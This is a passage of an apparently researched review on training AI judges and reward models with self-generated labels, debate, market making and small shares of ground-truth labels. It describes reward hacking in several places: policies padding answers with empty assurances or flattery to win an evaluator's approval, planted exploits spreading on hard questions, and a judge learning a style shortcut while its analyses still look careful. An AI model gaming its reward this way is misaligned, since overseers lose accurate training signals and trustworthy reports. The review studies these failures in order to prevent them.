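The benefit of updating the judge also varies, and with a smaller judge it was 0.56 and 2.75 points. When both judges were frozen, the smaller one led to an open-ended score 3.2 points higher than the larger one did, so gaps of a few points can arise for reasons unrelated to updating. When Llama-3.2-3B played the Challenger and the Solver, all of J-Zero's training added only 1.9 points on checkable benchmarks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

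Qwen and Gemma models graded the open-ended answers, so those scores depend on their judgments. Neither was the judge in training, but Zhou's experiments showed that answers that fool one judge often fool others. About two-thirds of the open-ended gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On a harder creative-writing test against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its win rate rose from 0.9% to 2.2%. The 1.66-point gain on benchmarks with checkable answers is smaller but better evidence.

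### When an assumed label is false

J-Zero's labels follow from how the answers were made. To find out how often the labels were right, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. Opus preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 87.9% of the first iteration's pairs and in about 66% later on. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of pairs at first. That figure stayed below 50% for three iterations and later reached 70–80%. Opus can be wrong too, but it had no part in the training.

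With equal numbers of each kind of pair, about 55% of the first iteration's labels agreed with Opus. If the judge can distinguish the better answer from the worse one but not how each was made, the gap between their scores settles at ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of labels that favour the better answer. The gap is 0.2 when the share is 55% and 0.85 when it reaches 70%. If the first iteration had used only combined answers, the gap would have been −1.3, and the judge would have learned to score the worse answer higher.

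A judge that can recognise who wrote an answer can also satisfy every Solver-over-Challenger label without assessing quality. Suppose the judge overrates flattery and the Solver learns to flatter. The Challenger gets no reward for its answers, so training doesn't push it to flatter too. The flattering answer is then labelled "better" in pair after pair, which strengthens the judge's mistake. The other pairs might correct the mistake if the Challenger leaves out the flattery when it combines the subtask answers, but nothing in the design ensures that it will. Neither kind of label changes when an answer is wrong, so neither is an anchor in the strict sense.

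J-Zero's judge doesn't seem to have gone wrong in this way. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate set of answer pairs with known labels, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten iterations. Most of the improvement came on pairs where the worse answer is the more elaborate one. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so the judge became less likely to prefer a worse answer because it was more elaborate. The false labels may have done little harm early on because the judge saw only about 500 pairs per iteration and learned slowly from them.

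Chu and colleagues say J-Zero uses "zero data", meaning that no outside tasks or labels enter the training loop. But the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model already trained on preference data curated by people and AI systems, and it scored 92.6% on RM-Bench before J-Zero training. The experiment therefore shows that labels from roles can help a good judge keep up with a policy, but not that they can produce a good judge from scratch. Chu and colleagues leave open how to co-train a judge that starts from the same base model as the other two models. They also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each method, which a developer without any labels could not do.

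A constructed label is safer when something can check it. Cooper, the mathematics system with a co-trained judge, also produces wrong answers on purpose, but a program confirms that each one is wrong, which no program can do for a resignation email. *SCOPE* (2026) has a similar trio of models, but its judge stays fixed and receives more information. The Challenger writes tasks about a source document, and the judge uses that document to write the grading criteria. The judge also screens the tasks, because without screening the Challenger drifted to generic ones unrelated to the document.

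### Games whose rules name the winner

J-Zero does not train its judge on who wins the game between Challenger and Solver, because the judge's own scores decide the winner. In a board game, the rules decide the winner, and AlphaZero learns from the results. It estimates who is winning with a value function, which *Diversifying AI* (2023) defines as the expected outcome, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

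Suppose the network rates a position at +0.8, then reaches it in ten games, losing nine and drawing one. The rules of chess determine these results regardless of the network's estimate. The average result is −0.9, and training pulls the estimate down towards it.

AlphaZero begins with random parameters, so its first estimates of a game's result are worthless. The result is easiest to estimate near the end of a game, when few moves remain that could change it. AlphaZero chooses moves by looking ahead and estimating the result from the positions it might reach, so better estimates of late positions improve its earlier moves. Better play then makes the result a more reliable guide to earlier positions. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) applies the method to chess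 variants with altered rules, so the network learns to predict results under those rules.

Language models can also train on game results. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. A fixed rule scores the final state, giving the winner 1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw. SPIRAL has no judge. Its closest equivalent is a running average of past results for each side of each game, which the algorithm subtracts from the latest result. If the player who moves first has averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

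SPIRAL's training raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. These gains are in the policy's own reasoning. SPIRAL did not train any component to score another model's answers.

### Debates, where the judge names the winner

In a debate, the result is the judge's own verdict, so a debate judge trained on results, as the chess network is, learns from labels it produced itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever side sounds more confident, and names that side the winner in ten debates out of ten. Training on those ten labels pushes that probability towards 1. This happens even if the confident side was wrong in nine of the debates, because the labels depend only on the judge's verdicts.

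In the maths debates of Kenton and colleagues, the critic nearly always won when there was no word limit. Their judge was frozen, but a judge trained on those results would have learned that nearly every solution is wrong.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) distinguishes a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks its answer, from the judge's accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the true answer. If two copies of the same debater argue both sides of every question, each copy wins half the time on average, whether the judge's accuracy is 90% or 10%.

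A separate network trained to predict a frozen judge's debate verdicts could learn something true, but only about which arguments that judge accepts, just as AlphaZero learns which positions lead to wins under the rules of chess. Lechner and colleagues describe conditions under which this would be enough. If the judge already has a correct rule for checking answers and both debaters know the rule, the best strategy is to propose the true answer and support it with an argument the opponent cannot refute, so the debaters learn the truth.

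### Training a judge to predict a later verdict

A debate can still provide useful labels if the judge's verdict after the arguments is better than its verdict beforehand. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, on programming and logic problems, debate improved verdicts only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. When debate does improve verdicts, developers could train a judge to give the later verdict before it has read any arguments. The New York University debate judge learned from later verdicts in some of its consultancies.

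Evan Hubinger made this the basis of a whole training method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. A predictor estimates the probability that a person will eventually answer yes.
2. An adversary writes an argument chosen to move that person's belief as far as possible from the prediction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing.
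4. The person considers all the arguments and gives a final belief. Training moves each of the predictor's estimates towards that belief, and rewards the adversary according to how far each argument moved the estimate.

Developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The predictor is a co-trained judge, and its training signal is a person's later verdict.

The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the answer is yes, and a trader knows an argument that would raise the price to 70 cents. The trader can buy, publish the argument and gain 30 cents a share. The price stops moving only when no trader has such an argument left, so a stable price already reflects the arguments that people could still make.

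An example shows what the judge gains and what can go wrong. Take 100 summaries of medical studies that look alike to the judge, 40 of them accurate. People accept 80 on a first reading. They may then hear arguments that point out real errors, or arguments that are merely persuasive:

| When people give the verdict | Accurate summaries accepted | Inaccurate summaries accepted | Score the judge learns | Judge's average loss |
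|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a first reading | 38 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After arguments that reveal errors | 38 of 40 | 7 of 60 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| After arguments that only persuade | 39 of 40 | 51 of 60 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

If the later verdicts are better informed, the judge's score moves from 0.80 to 0.45, close to the true share of 0.40. The judge now rejects these summaries and is correct on 60 of them instead of 40. A judge that could also see the details of each summary would learn which kinds fail under scrutiny, and could reward a policy for avoiding those kinds without anyone repeating the arguments.

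If people are more persuaded but no better informed, the score rises to 0.90 and the judge still accepts everything, with more confidence. Its loss is less than half that in the informed case, because people who nearly all agree are easy to predict. Its predictions may also be perfectly stable. A developer who watched the loss or waited for the estimates to settle would therefore wrongly prefer this judge to the one from the informed case.

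### Whether the final verdict deserves trust

Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after people have heard every possible reply. Hubinger thinks market making probably handles this problem better than debate, because the adversary can argue for any position while a debate considers only two, but does not hold this view strongly.

One commenter on the post doubts that the estimates will always settle. Suppose a person wants the sum of 100 numbers, which is about 1,000. The adversary claims to have drawn two of them at random, 20 and 30, and concludes that the sum must be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest. If some argument can shift the person from any answer, including the right one, the adversary has a reason to keep making such arguments. Hubinger replies that a later argument can expose the trick, so the adversary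 gains nothing from it in the long run. That holds only if the person finds the correction more convincing than the trick.

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds might also leave the verdict depending mostly on the judge's temperament and background. A second commenter gives the example of asking an educated person in 1690, over a few rounds of argument, whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger would wait for the estimates to converge, but does not claim to know what a predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it trained on.

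The method can also become circular. To help a person with questions too large to check, Hubinger would let the adversary's arguments cite the predictor's answers to other questions. A commenter points out that two false answers could then support each other. In a small example that stands for sums too long for a person to check, the predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify its claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. The labels would then depend on the predictor's mistakes. This cannot happen if each claim rests on simpler ones, down to claims that a person can check directly. Chess has this structure, since every game ends in a position that the rules can score, but arguments about ethics or politics often have no agreed simplest step.

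### Evidence on early and late verdicts

Researchers can measure whether a later verdict is more accurate by using questions with known answers. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions asked for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others asked whether a politician's statement was true. People answered an estimation question within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise the answer, and then three minutes more. For political statements, the periods were longer and people could search the web.

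The plan was to predict slow judgments from many fast ones, which are easier to collect. Slow judgments were significantly more accurate, but by less than expected. The data were also too noisy for the prediction methods to learn how individual people differed, and Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was a poor test of the idea. Nobody in this study was trying to mislead the participants, so the extra time could only help them think or look things up.

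Arguments can improve people's verdicts more than time alone, but they can also make them worse. In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, human accuracy rose after a debate. Among participants who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could train a judge on only the confident later verdicts, but this would mean discarding many labels. Further discussion among the participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after.

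Some language models' later verdicts were much worse. Gemma-3-4B picked the true statement 72.3% of the time before reading a debate and 47.5% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it read a single consultant's arguments. If developers trained Gemma-3-4B to predict its own later verdicts, it would learn to give up many correct answers.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested market making with a language model in place of the person. One copy of a model gave a probability, another made whatever argument would change it most, and the first revised its estimate up to nine times. They compared the accuracy of the first and last estimates for 16 models on five sets of questions. The last estimate was more accurate in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in the other 22. Accuracy rose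 by 6 to 10 points on average for Qwen models, but fell on four of the five sets for gpt-oss-20b.

So the last estimate was usually the better label, though some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances to reconsider. Gho and colleagues prompted their models but didn't train them, so the arguing copy could not learn which false arguments work, unlike the critic in the DeepMind debates, which learned this once training rewarded it for winning.

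## Judges trained mostly on their own labels with a little ground truth added

Training on self-generated labels can collapse, but labelling every question is often too expensive, so developers can buy true labels for some questions and use the system's own verdicts for the rest. They still need some outside truth because, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the record of a training run looks the same whether all the answers the judge accepted were right or some were wrong. Logging therefore can't expose the mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin also show that auditing some accepted answers against the truth can make errors rarer and correct answers more common, provided the correction is stronger than the effect of the judge's reward. The share of true labels that sufficed in experiments ranged from 1% to 40%.

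### True answers on 1% of prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the grade-school problems of GSM8K by asking an evaluator about its solutions:

1. The policy writes six solutions to a problem.
2. The evaluator reads the problem, one solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?"
3. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes".
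4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the six solutions and makes the above-average ones more probable.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with rewards from the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions either filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

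In two further runs, the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included the answer and fell only slightly when 1% did.

The policy's reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives its solution, which may explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose an honest, correct solution gets a probability of 0.97, and a wrong one padded with assurances gets 0.99. Their rewards are −0.03 and −0.01, so the padding gains 0.02. But if the evaluator can see the true answer and gives the wrong solution only 0.02, the reward is −3.91. The policy then loses 3.9, as much as it gains on about 190 other prompts. With true answers on 1% of prompts, there are only 99 other prompts for each one that has a true answer, so padding would lose more than it gains. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide the rewards by their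 standard deviation within each group, as many similar algorithms do. That step would make the small gain and the large loss count about equally.

The evaluator in these runs was the policy itself with its current parameters, so it changed at every update, but it was never trained to judge. On labelled prompts it read the true answer as text, and no label corrected its verdicts. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness, but they did not test whether it became better at rejecting wrong solutions when it could not see the answer. The policy may instead have stopped writing the kind of solution that earned low rewards on labelled prompts. In a shorter experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the live evaluator. The result therefore shows that one policy's reward needed few true answers on fairly easy problems,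 but not that 1% of true labels would keep a co-trained judge accurate.

A self-generated reward can also do harm when every question has a true label. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about a text passage using two rewards: one for matching the known answer, and one based on the evaluator's opinion of whether the passage supported the answer. Compared with using the matching reward alone, this raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test whose passages contradict common knowledge. But average accuracy on the kinds of question used in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. On one of the eight datasets, it fell to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

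### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its judge first on expert grades and later on labels that the judge helped to produce. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs. A correct final answer is not enough to show that a proof is sound, and often there is no final answer to check. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then graded a random sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Shao and colleagues do not say how many proofs the mathematicians graded.

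The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave a score. Its reward was at first 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so it earned 0.5 for giving 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0. It could earn the full reward by giving that proof a 0, even if it invented the fault. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to check whether each reported fault was real and justified the score. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault could reduce it to zero. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured that improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it.

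The policy writes the proofs and also has to assess them. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A policy that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0, but it earns 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails.

DeepSeek alternated between the two jobs, training the verifier first in each round and then training the policy against it. As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and human grading took longer. Shao and colleagues replaced it with an automatic procedure:

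1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several runs of the meta-verification step vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. In unclear cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

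In the last two rounds, this procedure supplied all the new labels. Repetition removes random errors but not shared ones, as with a panel of human labellers. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, all 30 will miss it only about 4% of the time. But a proof with a fault that the verifier never detects gets the label "1", which trains the next verifier to keep passing it.

Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures. The stronger evidence is from competitions, where experts graded the finished proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model wrote and revised many proofs of each problem and ran 64 analyses on each proof.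 Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64, so the verifier's verdicts matched the experts' grades on those problems. Shao and colleagues did not compare this verifier with one trained without the rounds of automatic labeling, so it is unclear how much those rounds helped.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, measured how often automatic proof labels agree with people's judgments. The team had three language models give five verdicts on each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted these into batches by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the way it was prompted. People then checked up to about 2.5% of each batch, and the team discarded any batch in which the checkers agreed with too few of the labels. Only 18 of 30 batches passed. In those, the checkers agreed with 94.3% of the labels,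 though this figure is probably slightly too high because the same checks decided which batches to keep. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for grading everything by hand. A 32-billion-parameter verifier trained on the resulting data improved from 72.5% to 82.4% on proofs graded by people.

Unanimous agreement among models was not reliable enough in two of five batches. DeepSeek's procedure differs because it also checks each reported fault, but the result is still a reason to want figures on its reliability.

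### Mixing labelled and unlabelled questions

Most other work on mixing ground truth with a model's own labels uses problems that have a final answer. The policy is rewarded for matching the answer key on labelled questions and for matching the majority answer among its own attempts on the rest.

Simply mixing true labels with a judge's own labels may not help. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used true labels for a random 20% of competition-style mathematics questions and majority votes for the rest. Training still collapsed, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32.2% across six benchmarks, compared with 32.0% using votes alone and 41.1% using true labels for every question. Training on only the labelled 20% worked better than the mixture.

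The proposed remedy, CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first estimates from the policy's attempts whether the majority answer is right, and CARE uses that answer as the label only on the questions where it looks most likely to be right. The second estimates which of the remaining questions have true labels that would change the policy's update most. CARE gets true labels for those questions and drops the rest. With the same 20% labelling budget, the average rose to 37.1%, and on a smaller model a 40% budget matched full labelling.

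The first classifier is a small co-trained judge, since it learns from true labels on the current policy's attempts. But CARE never obtains a true label for a question whose vote it accepts as reliable, so if the policy is confidently wrong and the classifier accepts its answer, nothing corrects either of them.

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses true labels to decide which votes to trust. During training, it tracks the success rate on each labelled question and the share of attempts that match the majority answer on each unlabelled one. It trains on an unlabelled question only if its curve resembles those of the labelled questions. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions, the policy averaged 42.6% on mathematics. The 1,000 labelled questions alone gave 39.4%, adding unfiltered votes gave 39.2%, and labelling all 4,000 questions gave 43.1%.

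They also trained on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions and matched a run on 45,000 labelled ones (45.6% against 45.5%). They describe this as using 10% of the labels, but a quarter of the questions in the mixture had true answers. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from the same group, reports that filtered mixing with 500 labels raised the score on a business task by up to 14 points.

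*MemReward* (2026) replaces the vote with a small network that predicts rewards from similar labelled attempts. The table compares these mixtures.

| Work | Share with true labels | Signal for the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentschler and Roberts | 1% | The evaluator's verdict | Slight loss of accuracy |
| Rentschler and Roberts | 10% | The evaluator's verdict | Stable |
| Wang and colleagues | 20%, random | Majority vote | 32.2% (41.1% with all labels) |
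| Wang and colleagues | 20%, chosen | Trusted votes only | 37.1% (41.1% with all labels) |
| *MemReward* | 20% of attempts | Predicted reward | About 97% of the full-label result |
| *TRAPO* | 25% | Filtered votes | 42.6% (43.1% with all labels) |

The share of true labels also differs from their weight in training. In *PerSPL* (2026), a reward model trains on human comparisons, labels more pairs itself, and then retrains from random parameters on both kinds of label. Every round includes the human comparisons at a fixed weight. If that weight is one half, even a few human comparisons have as much influence as all the self-made labels together. The self-made labels can still be wrong, though. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which similarly retrains a reward model on its own labels, names the spread of labelling errors from round to round as a main challenge.

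### Why a small share can be enough

A few true labels can stop an exploit that works on every question. Suppose the policy has a trick that the self-judge always accepts and that always produces a wrong answer. If a share g of the questions have true labels, the trick succeeds on the other 1 − g. Honest attempts succeed at a rate a on labelled questions, where a is the policy's real accuracy, and at a rate h on the others, where h is how often the self-judge accepts honest work. Honest work earns more than the trick when

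g × a + (1 − g) × h > 1 − g

which means that g must be greater than (1 − h) / (1 − h + a).

| Questions | Real accuracy (a) | Honest work accepted (h) | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 98% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Hard | 30% | 60% | 57% |

A model gains little from the trick on easy questions because honest work nearly always passes, so an occasional rejection is enough to remove the advantage. The gain is large on hard questions, so the trick has to be rejected often.

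Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, derive a similar condition from how training works. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on some questions, the answer becomes less likely on those questions and also on others, because all questions share the same parameters. In a simplified case, the wrong answer becomes more common while the share of questions on which the checker accepts it is greater than the policy's overall pass rate, and less common once the pass rate is higher. This fits the late collapse in GSM8K, where the pass rate was already high and a few rejections could bring the acceptance share below it.

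An experiment tested the idea on a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the checker accepted. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the checker rejected each of those answers on the other 63 problems. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0%, not clearly different from the start. The exact outcome depended on the learning rate, so the condition indicates the direction of the effect but can't be used to calculate a labelling budget.

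The same reasoning may explain why 1% was enough for Rentschler and Roberts while 20% failed for Wang and colleagues. The GSM8K policy had the same habit on every question. A policy trained on majority votes can be wrong in a different way on each question, and learning that 12 is the wrong answer to one problem does little to correct a confident wrong answer of 45 to another. The competition questions were also harder, and Wang and colleagues' algorithm divided rewards by their standard deviation. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

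### When the true labels miss the problem

True labels tend to be cheapest on easy questions, but a developer who checks only those may miss exploits that the policy uses on hard ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, planted exploits in a policy's early training and then trained it against several language-model judges. The policy took up an exploit in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard question, the exploit was often the only attempt in its group to earn a reward, so the algorithm reinforced it strongly.

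A small labelled set can also be unrepresentative of the rest of the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its prompt on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, it agreed on only about 41% of the other 39, even though more than a quarter of the projects had been used for tuning, a larger labelled share than in any mixture in the table.

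Unlabelled data can also hurt when it comes from a different subject. When Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other fields, all four unfiltered mixtures did worse on mathematics than the labelled questions alone (35.2% to 38.6%, against 39.4%). Filtering raised the score to 41.0%. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the mismatch is in difficulty. Experts graded proofs in the earlier rounds, and automatic labels replaced their grades when the policy was strongest and its mistakes were hardest to find.

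Finally, a policy may learn which questions have true labels. If all the labelled questions ask for a number and all the others ask for an essay, it can give correct numbers and still write essays that exploit the judge's errors. Li and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving each multiplication problem its own parameters. Rejections on one problem then had no effect on any other, and the number of problems on which the same wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered. Rentschler and Roberts avoided this because their labelled prompts came from the same dataset as the rest and only the evaluator saw the added answer. This is harder to arrange for developers who label essays or advice, since the answers that experts can check usually differ in topic and form from those they can't.

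## Whether judging skill learned on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

One objection to training a judge on true labels is that developers have such labels only for questions that don't need a judge. When a question has an answer key, developers can reward the policy for matching it. Tasks such as writing essays, giving advice or planning research have no answer key, so there are no true labels to train the judge on.

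The usual approach is to train the judge on questions whose answers developers know and use it on questions whose answers they don't. This works only if enough of the judge's skill carries over. A judge that has seen thousands of confident wrong answers in mathematics might learn to distrust confidence everywhere, and to look for the step on which an argument depends. But some of what it learns can't help elsewhere, such as checking an algebra problem by solving it again, because no such check exists for a eulogy.

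### The test proposed at Anthropic

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan proposed a way to find out:

1. Researchers collect several tasks with reliable answers, either because the questions have definite answers or because many experts have labelled them.
2. They train a debater to argue about these tasks, and at the same time train the judge on the correct answers.
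3. They confirm that the judge improves on new questions from the same tasks.
4. They freeze the judge and move to a task it has never seen. A debater, preferably a separate model from the first, trains to win this judge's verdicts on the new task.
5. The researchers know the answers to the new task too, but use them only to measure how often the judge is right.

The new task stands in for an uncheckable one because neither the judge nor the debater receives true labels for it, though the researchers can audit the verdicts. Radhakrishnan hoped that the judge would become reliably accurate once the debater had learned to argue well. If the judge's accuracy fell while the debater's reward rose, the debater would have found weaknesses that the earlier training had not removed.

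The judge is frozen in step 4 because the only labels left would be its own verdicts. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a judge that kept training on its own verdicts. It had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a concise reply, and then decide whether an answer complied. The answers stayed the same from round to round, but the judge accepted fewer each time until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every round.

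No published experiment appears to have tested this fully. Radhakrishnan considered the main obstacle to be a shortage of suitable tasks, which must have known answers but be too hard for the judge without the debater's help. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to manage debates on grade-school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the trained moderator also improves accuracy on competition mathematics and commonsense reasoning questions. This is only a partial test, because all of these questions have answer keys and the moderator seems to learn when further debate is useful and when a debate is ready for a decision.

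Other experiments have tested parts of the idea. They differ in how far the new task is from the old one. The new task may cover another subject, include harder questions, or use a different standard for a good answer.

### Another subject

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge solutions to mathematics problems before training it to solve them. Two models wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known answer. Duo and colleagues kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each problem. They favoured problems that the models solved only some of the time, because wrong solutions to those tend to be nearly right. The judge read each solution without the long reasoning before it, wrote a short analysis and gave a verdict. Its reward was 1 if the verdict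 matched the label and 0 otherwise.

They then tested the model on five sets of competition mathematics and on five benchmarks in other areas: graduate-level science, programming, general knowledge, logic puzzles and following instructions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 73.7% |
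| Judging only | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| Both mixed together, then solving | 79.7% | 75.0% |

Practice at judging mathematics helped in other areas, while practice at solving it did not. Judging alone accounts for 3.3 of the 3.6 points that the full method gained outside mathematics, and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks.

These figures, however, measure how well the model answers questions, not how well it judges other models' answers. A model may write better code after learning to spot mistakes in algebra and still be a poor judge of someone else's code. All five benchmarks, including the one for following instructions, can also be checked automatically. The experiment shows that learning to judge mathematics affects a model's performance outside mathematics. This makes it more plausible that judging skill also carries over, but the experiment does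 not test that directly.

Li, who also worked on *JudgeRLVR*, and two co-authors write in the later paper that the mathematics judge transfers to all other domains and beats judges trained with domain-specific rewards. The results in *JudgeRLVR* contain no such comparison. Li and the co-authors argue on theoretical grounds that a label of "correct" or "incorrect" carries no details about the subject, so a judge has no reason to learn any.

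An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how this can fail. They trained a judge on mathematics, code and logic, with correct solutions from one family of models, Gemini, and incorrect ones from another, MiMo. Gemini's solutions were longer and had a recognisable style, and the judge learned to detect these features because that was easier than checking the reasoning. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced held-out set stopped improving, and its written analyses still read like careful checks of the mathematics. Accuracy began to rise again after the team balanced the sources. On a task without known answers, nobody could have built the held-out set that exposed the problem.

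In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured verification itself on a new subject. Their verifier uses the model's activations, the numbers inside it while it reasons, rather than the text of the solution. It records how these change from the start to the end of the reasoning, then averages the changes separately for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions. It accepts a new solution if the change is closer to the average for correct solutions than to the average for incorrect ones.

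To test the verifier, they had three models answer each question 64 times and kept the 16 attempts it ranked highest. They then compared the most common answer among those 16 with the most common answer among all 64. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, the verifier raised the smallest model's accuracy from 56.7% to 70.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the same model stayed at 44.4%, while the other two rose from 56.6% to 59.6% and from 61.1% to 62.6%. For both of the larger models, using only the highest-ranked attempt was worse than a majority vote among all 64. A little of what the verifier learned from mathematics seems to apply to science.

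Judging skill seems to carry over better when the new subject involves similar mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) trains judges for agents that operate computers and phones, and tests them on three benchmarks whose tasks never appeared in training. Untrained judges tend to be too lenient. The trained ones were still better at catching failures on all three, and a 9-billion-parameter judge beat general-purpose open models up to about 44 times its size. Training the judge in VeriCUA on desktop tasks also improved its judging of mobile ones. The skill may carry over because some failures, such as stopping before saving a file, are much the same on any device.

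### When a useful verifier stops helping

A judge can stay accurate on a new subject and still be of little use for training there. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, studied models that answer questions about images. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and a frozen Gemini model scored them without seeing the answer key. Lin used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a training pair for direct preference optimisation.

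On MathVista, a collection of mathematics questions with pictures, this worked well for the one policy and verifier that Lin tried. On MMMU, which covers many university subjects, Lin tried three policies with two verifiers each. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the MMMU figures are averages over the six combinations.

| Benchmark and labels | Questions used in training | New questions |
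|---|---|---|
| MathVista, verifier's scores | +9.6 | +8.0 |
| MMMU, verifier's scores | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| MMMU, correct answers | +6.7 | +0.8 |
| MMMU, only answers the verifier was confident in | +5.9 | +1.0 |

A developer who looked only at the training questions would have thought the verifier worked on both benchmarks. The loss on new MMMU questions is small and, with only 200 questions, could be partly chance, but the lack of a gain is clearer.

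The verifier's mistakes were only part of the problem, since even correct answers produced a gain of less than a point on new questions. Lin separates the two causes by comparing the directions in which different labels would push the policy's parameters. One angle, α, lies between the push from the verifier's labels and the push from correct labels on the same questions. It is large when the verifier is misleading. The other angle, β, lies between the push from correct labels on the training questions and the push from correct labels on new ones. It is large when even good lessons from the training questions do not apply elsewhere. If

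α + β < 90°

then a small step in the verifier's direction must also help on new questions, by the measure that the training optimises.
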